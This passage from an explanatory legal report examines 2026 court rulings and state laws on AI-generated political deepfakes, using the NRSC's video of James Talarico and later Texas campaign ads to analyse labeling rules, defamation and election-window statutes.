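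Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, sued in September 2024. The trial judge, Laura Provinzino, refused to suspend the law. She held that Kohls had no standing to sue over his labeled parodies because the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would take for real. She also found that Franson had undercut her claim of urgency by waiting 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction. The Eighth Circuit agreed about the delay on 9 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

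X filed its own lawsuit in 2025. Provinzino put the company's constitutional claims on hold during the other appeal (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). In December 2025, she dismissed its Section 230 claim because X lacked standing. Neither decision settled whether the ban violates the First Amendment, so other states cannot cite Minnesota as proof that a ban is constitutional. Minnesota prosecutors could still enforce the state's ban in the 2026 election.

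### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii lost on the merits in January 2026, when Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for the satirical site The Babylon Bee, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The state's 2024 law, Act 191, prohibited "materially deceptive media" that risked changing how people voted or harming a candidate's reputation or prospects. Like Mendez, Park found that the law discriminated by content and speaker and restricted protected political speech.

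Montana's law is a better test of labeling because its supporters presented it as only a labeling requirement. The Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025) requires a disclosure for deepfakes in election communications during the 60 days before an election. Its preamble describes generative AI as a threat to free and fair elections. In KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, its main sponsor, Janet Ellis, said of deepfakes that the law "doesn't prohibit that from going up."

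The facts of the Montana case also resemble the Talarico video more closely than Kohls's do. A political committee called Accountability in State Government mailed flyers with photographs of three candidates, altered to add pride flags and buttons with preferred pronouns. Like the NRSC, the committee used synthetic media to make opponents appear to celebrate LGBTQ causes. But Talarico really had written about pronouns on business cards, while the Montana committee added the flags and buttons itself.

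The three candidates complained to Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, who opened an investigation. The committee and its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel, sued in May 2026. Just before the August hearing, Gallus concluded that the flyers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026).

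The court ruled anyway, holding on 16 September that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and probably failed strict scrutiny, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The viewpoint problem was the same as California's, since the law required disclaimers on negative ads, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The order is preliminary and protects only Bartel and his committee, so Montana could still enforce the law against others. It shields their use of AI in the 2026 election, according to Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (2026).

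None of these windows would have helped Talarico much, because even California's 120-day window before the November election would not have included 11 March.

### Whether a label is safer than a ban

Courts may apply strict scrutiny to a required label, although legislators often assume they will accept one more readily than a ban. That assumption has a basis in campaign finance law. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld sponsor disclaimers, using a test less demanding than strict scrutiny. California asked Mendez to apply that test to its satire label, but he refused, writing that even transparency laws face strict scrutiny when they compel noncommercial speech.

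The labeling rules that failed in California and Montana were both selective. California's singled out satire and candidates' fakes of themselves, and Montana's singled out negative ads. A rule would have a better chance of surviving in court if it covered every realistic fake of a candidate, flattering or not, and its label took up little of the screen. Judges consider a label's size, and the Ninth Circuit once rejected a health warning that would have filled 20 percent of a soda advertisement, far more than Florida's AI label takes up.

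Phelan's Texas bill came fairly close to this model. It treated flattering and damaging fakes alike, though its lack of a satire exception would have been a weakness in court. The NRSC would have had trouble arguing that a label ruins such a video, since it added one voluntarily. It could still have objected to the state's wording, because a statement that the events never happened damages an ad much more than "AI GENERATED" does.

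None of the courts in the cases above ruled on a neutral rule of this kind, so its advantage over a ban is a prediction. Those rulings also don't bind judges in Texas, which is in a different federal circuit. Texas state courts would start from *Stafford*.

### What regulation protects and what it risks

The best argument for regulation is that voters cannot judge a candidate if they do not know which of his appearances are real. Yeary's point about Stafford's texts applies here too, because a rule against passing off synthetic footage as real would have left the NRSC free to publish all of Talarico's tweets, mock them and call him an extremist. California's expert witness said deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract.

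Deepfake laws also resemble some rules that courts already allow. EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) supported California by comparing its law to bans on impersonating government officials and on misusing a person's likeness. But the group conceded that Assembly Bill 2839 "sweeps more broadly."

Opponents of deepfake laws have a good practical example in Montana. Three politicians used the state's law against a critic, and the regulator concluded that the flyers were satire about four months after the first complaint. An official had to decide in an election year whether a joke about candidates was acceptable, and the committee needed lawyers before it got an answer. Not every official will back down. Satire is also hard to separate from deception, because it is often funny because the imitation is convincing. Mendez noted that some people had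 mistaken the plaintiffs' parodies for genuine ads.

Counter-speech, or replying publicly instead of punishing the speaker, worked reasonably well against the March video. Reporters identified the fake and explained which words were real, and Talarico had almost eight months to respond. Not everyone who watched the video will have read a correction, but a state would struggle to show that only a criminal penalty could protect voters so far from the election. It would have a much better case against an unlabeled fake released the weekend before the vote, when there is little time to reply. Texas would have lost that argument, its best one for making such fakes a crime, under the bills that removed the 30-day limit.

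### Defamation: actual malice and altered quotations

Mendez reasoned that existing remedies, including defamation and privacy claims, made California's law unnecessary. Those claims would have helped Talarico little. A defamation plaintiff must prove a false statement of fact that damaged his reputation, and a viewer can mistake fake footage for real without thinking less of the person in it. The privacy claim that best fits a deepfake is for placing someone in a "false light," but Texas does not recognize that claim. The state's supreme court rejected it in *Cain v. Hearst Corp.* (1994).

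As a candidate, Talarico would also have to prove "actual malice," a standard from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), with clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of any hostility toward the person. The Supreme Court adopted the rule because people who fear a lawsuit over every honest mistake will avoid criticizing officials.

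*Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) applied this standard to quotations. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, sued over articles by Janet Malcolm that quoted him saying things he denied having said, such as calling himself an "intellectual gigolo." The Court observed that writers routinely tidy up what people tell them, so it held that deliberately changing a speaker's words is not knowing falsehood unless the change materially alters the meaning.

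The Court also described two ways an invented quotation can injure someone. It may attribute a damaging fact to the speaker, such as a confession to a crime. It may also make the speaker look bad because of the way it is phrased, or just because he seems to have said it, even if what it asserts is harmless. Masson won the right to a trial but lost before a jury in 1994.

The real tweets give Talarico almost nothing to sue over, because he wrote them. His best complaint would be about what the NRSC cut. In *Turner v. KTRK Television* (2000), the Texas Supreme Court held that a report can be defamatory if it arranges true facts to create a false impression. Sylvester Turner, a state representative who had run for mayor of Houston, won on that point but lost the case because he could not prove actual malice. Talarico could argue that the line about radicalized white men reads differently without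 the list of shooting victims before it. But he did make the claim about domestic terrorism, and the list explains that claim but doesn't change its meaning.

The thirty words of added remarks are a more promising basis for a defamation claim. Public figures usually lose because they cannot show what the publisher knew, but the NRSC knew that it had written the remarks itself. Under *Masson*, however, the added words must also materially change the meaning. The committee would argue that "So true, so true" adds nothing because people generally agree with their own tweets.

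Talarico could answer that the remarks are about the present, and that he is now more guarded about the tweets than the video suggests. The line "Should have been a preacher" also makes him look vain, which is close to the second kind of injury in *Masson*. A court might accept that the meaning changed and still reject the claim, because Texas judges ask whether the false version hurt the plaintiff's reputation more than the truth would have. Among the voters the NRSC wanted to reach, the tweets themselves probably caused most of the harm to his reputation.

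The AI label helps the NRSC argue that no reasonable viewer could take the performance as fact. In *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004), a Dallas newspaper published an invented story about a judge who jailed a six-year-old over a book report. Some readers believed it, and the paper had not marked it as satire. The Texas Supreme Court still ruled for the paper, because the test is how a reasonable reader would understand the whole article. Under that test, Farid's failure to notice the label would not decide the case. The NRSC may have a harder case than the newspaper did, though, because the story contained absurd details and the video looks real.

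Second, the label is evidence of the NRSC's state of mind. Under *Isaacks*, actual malice in satire depends on whether the publisher knew, or recklessly ignored, that people could reasonably take the piece as stating actual facts. As with intent to deceive under the Texas crime, the label and the press release help the NRSC and the label's faint type hurts it, though probably not enough to give Talarico clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. The label helps less against a claim about the added remarks, because it does not reveal that the NRSC wrote them.

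No defamation suit over the video is publicly known. Texas allows one year to file, so Talarico's deadline is 11 March 2027, and under state law he is expected to ask the publisher for a correction or retraction first. In state court, the NRSC could seek early dismissal under the Texas Citizens Participation Act, which protects speech on public issues. If it succeeded, Talarico would have to pay its legal fees. He would also have to show a jury how much the video damaged his reputation, which could be difficult because Texans elected him to the Senate eight months later.

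## From the March video to the November 2026 election

Other sponsors also released ads with AI-generated depictions of Talarico after the NRSC's March video. A conservative nonprofit released six in June, and Ken Paxton, by then his opponent, released another in September. These ads raise different legal questions from the March video, because federal law treats candidates, party committees and independent groups differently. That fall, a candidate in a different race, for lieutenant governor, asked police to enforce the Texas deepfake law.

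### Citizens for Sanity's June ads

In one of the June ads, a lifelike Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" from *The Sound of Music*, with lines about hormones and "changing the gender of all your offspring." Tuquero reported that the 15-second ad had millions of views. Another ad in the series shows Talarico as a disheveled street preacher wearing a sign that reads "God is nonbinary." The sponsor, Citizens for Sanity, does not disclose its donors and did not respond to Tuquero's questions. The Daily Caller, a conservative news site, reported that the group was spending "six figures" on the ad campaign, according to Common Dreams.

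The song refers to a 2023 podcast on which Talarico said he loved "the trans children who showed up yesterday at the state Capitol" to protest a bill banning transition-related care for minors. In March 2026 a Republican National Committee account on X shortened the exchange so that Talarico, asked to name something he loved besides family and friends, answered only "Trans children." That post had 1.3 million views. The edit needed no AI, and a rule against deepfakes would not cover a shortened quotation. Citizens for Sanity wrote new words and made Talarico sing them, so it could not use the NRSC's defense that the words were his own.

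The federal impersonation ban is even less likely to cover Citizens for Sanity than the NRSC. The ban restricts candidates and their agents. A party committee is allowed to plan some advertising with its candidates, but if an independent group plans an ad with a campaign, the cost can count as an illegal contribution, so the group has a strong reason to avoid working with campaigns.

Citizens for Sanity also paid to run its ads, whereas the NRSC's video is confirmed to have been distributed only in a free post. Tuquero found spending on Citizens for Sanity's ads in Meta's public archive, so Meta's rules required the group to declare its use of AI. It is unclear whether viewers saw a notice from Meta.

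Paying for placement can also trigger the federal requirement for a sponsor disclaimer. The song probably did not need one unless Citizens for Sanity is a political committee, as the NRSC is, because it neither urges a vote nor asks for money. A nonprofit could therefore spend six figures on a fake Talarico and have fewer disclosure duties than the NRSC would have had on a much smaller purchase.

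The ad had no AI label, according to Common Dreams, and nothing in it told viewers that Talarico had never sung the words. That omission could help prove the intent to deceive that the Texas crime requires, but Common Dreams also thought the ad was unlikely to fool most voters. A jury might more readily find that intent behind the March video, which was more believable even with its faint label.

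The singing ad appeared by 9 June, 147 days before the general election and outside the 30-day window. That was also 14 days after the Republican runoff, so the ad could be covered if "within 30 days of an election" includes the days afterward. That reading is strained, however, and Talarico was not on the runoff ballot.

No complaint, lawsuit or prosecution over the June ads is publicly known. Their critics mostly treated them as legal. Taylor Lorenz, a liberal technology journalist, said such undisclosed AI advertising should become illegal "yesterday." Frank DeVito, a lawyer at the conservative Napa Legal Institute, called Talarico "awful" but objected to using AI to show an opponent saying or doing things he had not.

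### Paxton's September ad

*Ken Paxton put out an AI-generated attack ad* (Asch, 2026) reported on 11 September that Paxton had joined the growing number of candidates who use AI to depict their opponents. As a candidate for federal office, Paxton met the first condition of the federal impersonation ban without anyone having to show that he was acting as someone else's agent. Having to show this was the main obstacle to applying the ban to the NRSC.

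A complainant would still have had to show that Paxton fraudulently misrepresented himself as speaking or acting for Talarico. An ad that showed an AI-generated Talarico speaking invented lines would fit Public Citizen's reading of the ban and resemble the FEC's example of a candidate who attributes damaging letters to an opponent. An ad that only placed Talarico in an invented scene would resemble that example less. Under the FEC's past decisions, Paxton would also have had a good defense if the ad clearly identified his campaign as its source. Federal law requires a candidate's paid ads to carry a disclaimer identifying who paid for them, so complying would have helped him defend against a charge of impersonation.

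The Texas crime was no more likely to apply, because on 11 September the election was still 53 days away and the federal-office exclusion protects a US Senate candidate under either possible reading. The federal ban was therefore the more relevant law for Paxton, and the Texas law was more relevant for the NRSC.

No FEC complaint about the ad is publicly known. Without a quorum, the commission could not have opened an investigation. A complainant must wait 120 days before suing the FEC, so someone who complained on 11 September would have had to wait until 9 January 2027, more than two months after the election.

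Rules that apply only to candidates would also not have covered most of the advertising in this race. Sponsors spent more than $112 million on ads in the Texas Senate contest between 8 and 27 September, according to *2026 elections* (2026), a page of releases from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. Outside groups spent 82.5 percent of that, or about $92 million. Paxton himself spent almost nothing, which suggests that his AI ad had little money behind it in those weeks.

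Paxton coordinated about $800,000 of spending with the Republican Party. It is unclear whether any of the ads it paid for used AI, but evidence of coordination was missing in the case of the March video. If Paxton's campaign had asked a party committee for a deepfake of Talarico, a complainant could have argued that the committee was his agent and that the federal ban covered it too.

### Ads after 4 October

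The 30-day window before the general election opened on 4 October. Advertising in the Senate race continued through the month, though the Wesleyan Media Project found that spending in Texas fell in the second half. *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* (Shamy, 2026) put total ad spending in the race at $500 million and rising on 26 October. It is unclear which AI ads about Talarico were still running.

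For any that were, the date would no longer have been a defense. For example, if Citizens for Sanity had paid to run the singing ad again in October, a prosecutor would not have needed to argue that leaving an old post online is a crime.

The other obstacles to prosecution would have remained, including the federal-office exclusion, preemption, the First Amendment and the need to prove intent to deceive. No prosecution over an October ad about Talarico is publicly known, so no court resolved these questions in his race.

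### Vikki Goodwin's complaint against Dan Patrick

On Saturday 19 September, Vikki Goodwin, a state representative and the Democratic nominee for lieutenant governor, filed a complaint with the Travis County Sheriff's Office against Dan Patrick, the Republican incumbent. His campaign had released two ads with AI-generated videos of her, and both were on his X account. In an affidavit submitted with the complaint, Goodwin swore that the woman in the video was not her, despite the likeness, and that she had never said or done what it showed (Leggio, 2026, *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*).

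The affidavit, which closely follows the 2019 law, accused Patrick of posting the video with intent to "deceive Texans, injure a candidate, or influence the result of an election." The affidavit lists these as alternatives, but the law requires a prosecutor to prove an intent to deceive and also an intent either to injure a candidate or to influence the result.

The harder problem was the calendar.

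| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the general election |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September | Goodwin files her complaint; the ads are still online | 45 |
| 20 September | Patrick's posts come down | 44 |
| 4 October | The 30-day window opens | 30 |
| 19 October | In-person early voting begins | 15 |
| 3 November | General election | 0 |

Goodwin argued that the posts were already illegal because early in-person voting would begin on 19 October and mail ballots would go out soon. She filed exactly 30 days before 19 October, so if "an election" starts when people can first vote in person, the ads were online on the first day of the 30-day window.

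There is a practical case for her reading, because a deepfake can influence early voters too, and they cannot take back their ballots after learning that a video was fake. But the 2019 law does not mention early voting, and "within 30 days of an election" ordinarily means 30 days counted from election day. Goodwin's argument about mail ballots would also make the start of the window uncertain. Federal law requires states to send military and overseas voters the ballots they have requested at least 45 days before a federal election, which in 2026 was the day she filed. Counting 30 days back from that date would make a deepfake criminal from 20 August. A judge who found the statute ambiguous would have to choose the reading that favored Patrick.

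If Patrick posted the ads before 19 September, the original posts would have been too early even by Goodwin's count from in-person voting, so she would also have had to argue that leaving a video online counts as distributing it.

Allen Blakemore, a spokesman for Patrick's campaign, made two arguments to The New York Times. He called the ads "an obvious parody" meant as entertainment and said that no reasonable person could see them otherwise. He also said that the campaign had not published or distributed them within 30 days of the election. The second argument is probably enough by itself, because on the ordinary reading the 30-day window opened 15 days after 19 September.

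The parody defense is less certain. The 2019 law has no exception for parody, and its test is what the video's creator intended, not what a reasonable person would believe. Still, a fake so obvious that nobody would take it for real is strong evidence that its maker did not intend to deceive. This argument would be weak for the NRSC because its video looked real.

The posts were gone the day after Goodwin filed. Her communications director, Sophia Mirto, said that taking them down "seems like an admission of guilt." The removal is weak evidence of guilt, because even a campaign that believed its ads were legal would have had a good reason to take them down before 4 October. Leaving them up would have invited the argument that it was distributing them inside the window. It could also have provided a useful test of that argument.

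No charge or court ruling in the case is publicly known. The videos came down, though it is unclear whether Goodwin's complaint was the reason. The case did not resolve the uncertainty about what the 2019 law means.

A prosecution of Patrick would nevertheless have tested the law more directly than one over the Talarico video. He and Goodwin were both running for state office, so neither the federal-office exclusion nor the federal act that preempts some state rules on US Senate campaigns would have applied. A court could have gone straight to the date, the intent to deceive and the constitutional objections. It might have decided, for example, whether the deepfake law is still constitutional after *Ex parte Stafford*, which a judge in a case against the NRSC might never have reached.

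The choice of prosecutor would have been awkward in either race. If the sheriff's office had found probable cause against Patrick, the 2025 act would have required it to send its report to Attorney General Paxton, who had released an AI ad about his own opponent by 11 September.

### How much campaigns spent on AI ads

Most of the national figures on AI ads in 2026 come from the Wesleyan Media Project. It published its first count in May in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), an update in September in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), and an estimate of $137 million in spending on AI ads on 15 October in *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) gives more of the October results, and EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead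 of U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives the Republican share of the spending.

| Release in 2026 | AI ads identified | Estimated spending | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Ads with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | – | – | – |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 88% | 27% |

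For the whole 2024 cycle, the project had identified less than $50,000 in spending on such ads.

The researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for ads with AI labels and having their own staff flag likely uses of AI for the team to confirm. They also used reports from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, and its estimates of what each sponsor spent. The count covers broadcast television, streaming television and digital ads.

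The project describes its figures as an undercount, because viewers often cannot tell that a sponsor used AI. Vinny Minchillo, a Republican ad maker, told Shamy that he had used AI for a transition between two shots and to turn a still image into a moving one. Researchers could easily miss such ads. The share of AI ads with labels is probably overstated, because researchers can easily find labeled ads by searching for the labels, but an unlabeled ad is counted only if somebody notices the AI.

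These totals include any ad that the researchers believe someone "generated or enhanced" with AI, whether it shows a fabricated speech or an artificial background. They therefore do not show how much campaigns spent on deepfakes of their opponents. The totals also count only what sponsors paid to show the ads. A free post like the NRSC's adds nothing, however many people watch it, so the March video may not appear in the spending figures.

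After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a higher total and attributed 90 percent of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. The increase it reported from 2024, more than 3,000 times, fits Wesleyan's earlier figure, so the new total probably continues the same count. The 90 percent is harder to reconcile with Wesleyan's October numbers. To raise the Republican share of ads from 81 to 90 percent, the researchers would have had to add at least 200 Republican ads and no others in about four weeks. The figure may instead be the Republican share of spending, which was already 88 percent in October.

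### What voters thought of fake opponents

Campaigns adopted these ads although most voters say they dislike them. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026), published on 9 October, reports a survey of 1,568 likely voters commissioned by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation. Ninety-five percent said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. If the video carried a notice disclosing the AI, 93 percent still objected.

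The question fits the thirty words that the NRSC invented for Talarico. It fits the rest of the script less well because he wrote the tweets, and some respondents might have been more tolerant of an AI-generated candidate reading real statements. Respondents were also judging a general description, which tends to produce more agreement than a real ad against a politician they dislike.

The small difference between the two answers is awkward for legislators who want to require labels, because voters seem to object to inventing an opponent's speech even when the sponsor admits it. But legislators cannot ban a political ad merely because most people find it unacceptable, and courts are more likely to accept a rule that prevents deception than one that enforces good taste. A label can still tell viewers that a performance never happened, even if they disapprove of the ad.

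The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) takes a position close to the voters'. Under its policy, a disclaimer does not excuse a deepfake. The policy also covers uses outside advertising, which could include a free post, but it applies only to members. The industry has also rewarded AI ads, however. A video from Cornyn's campaign showed an AI-generated Wesley Hunt parading a small Pomeranian, with the line "That dog don't hunt." FP1 Strategies, the consulting firm that made the video, said it took one day. According to Shamy, the video won four Reed Awards, which are prizes for political advertising.

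AI ads may work even when people disapprove of them. *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reports a poll for Scripps News in which roughly four in ten voters said AI ads had fooled them. That is a poor measure of deception, since people who still believe a fake cannot report it, and others may think an ad used AI when it did not. An ad may also influence people who recognize it as fake. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that viewers might still have "negative emotions" about a public figure after seeing them do something bad in a synthetic ad. If so, even a perfect label would not prevent all of the damage to a candidate, and a law that requires deception would not cover the rest.

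### Talarico's victory

Talarico beat Paxton on 3 November 2026. The result does not show that the NRSC's video or the later AI ads failed, because nobody knows how he would have done without them. The video could have lost him votes in a race he won anyway. It could also have angered his supporters into donating or voting, or had no effect. To measure an ad's effect, researchers would need to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not, preferably by choosing at random who saw it.

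The election result doesn't show how much these ads influenced voters, because many other things influenced them too. The campaigns and outside groups spent more than $500 million on advertising, most of the race took place after the March video, and Republicans chose Paxton as their nominee more than two months after the NRSC posted it. Democrats also won enough seats elsewhere to take the Senate majority, so part of Talarico's support may have come from a national shift toward Democrats.

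Talarico's victory over Paxton also doesn't affect whether the ads were legal, since neither the federal impersonation ban nor the Texas deepfake crime depends on who wins.
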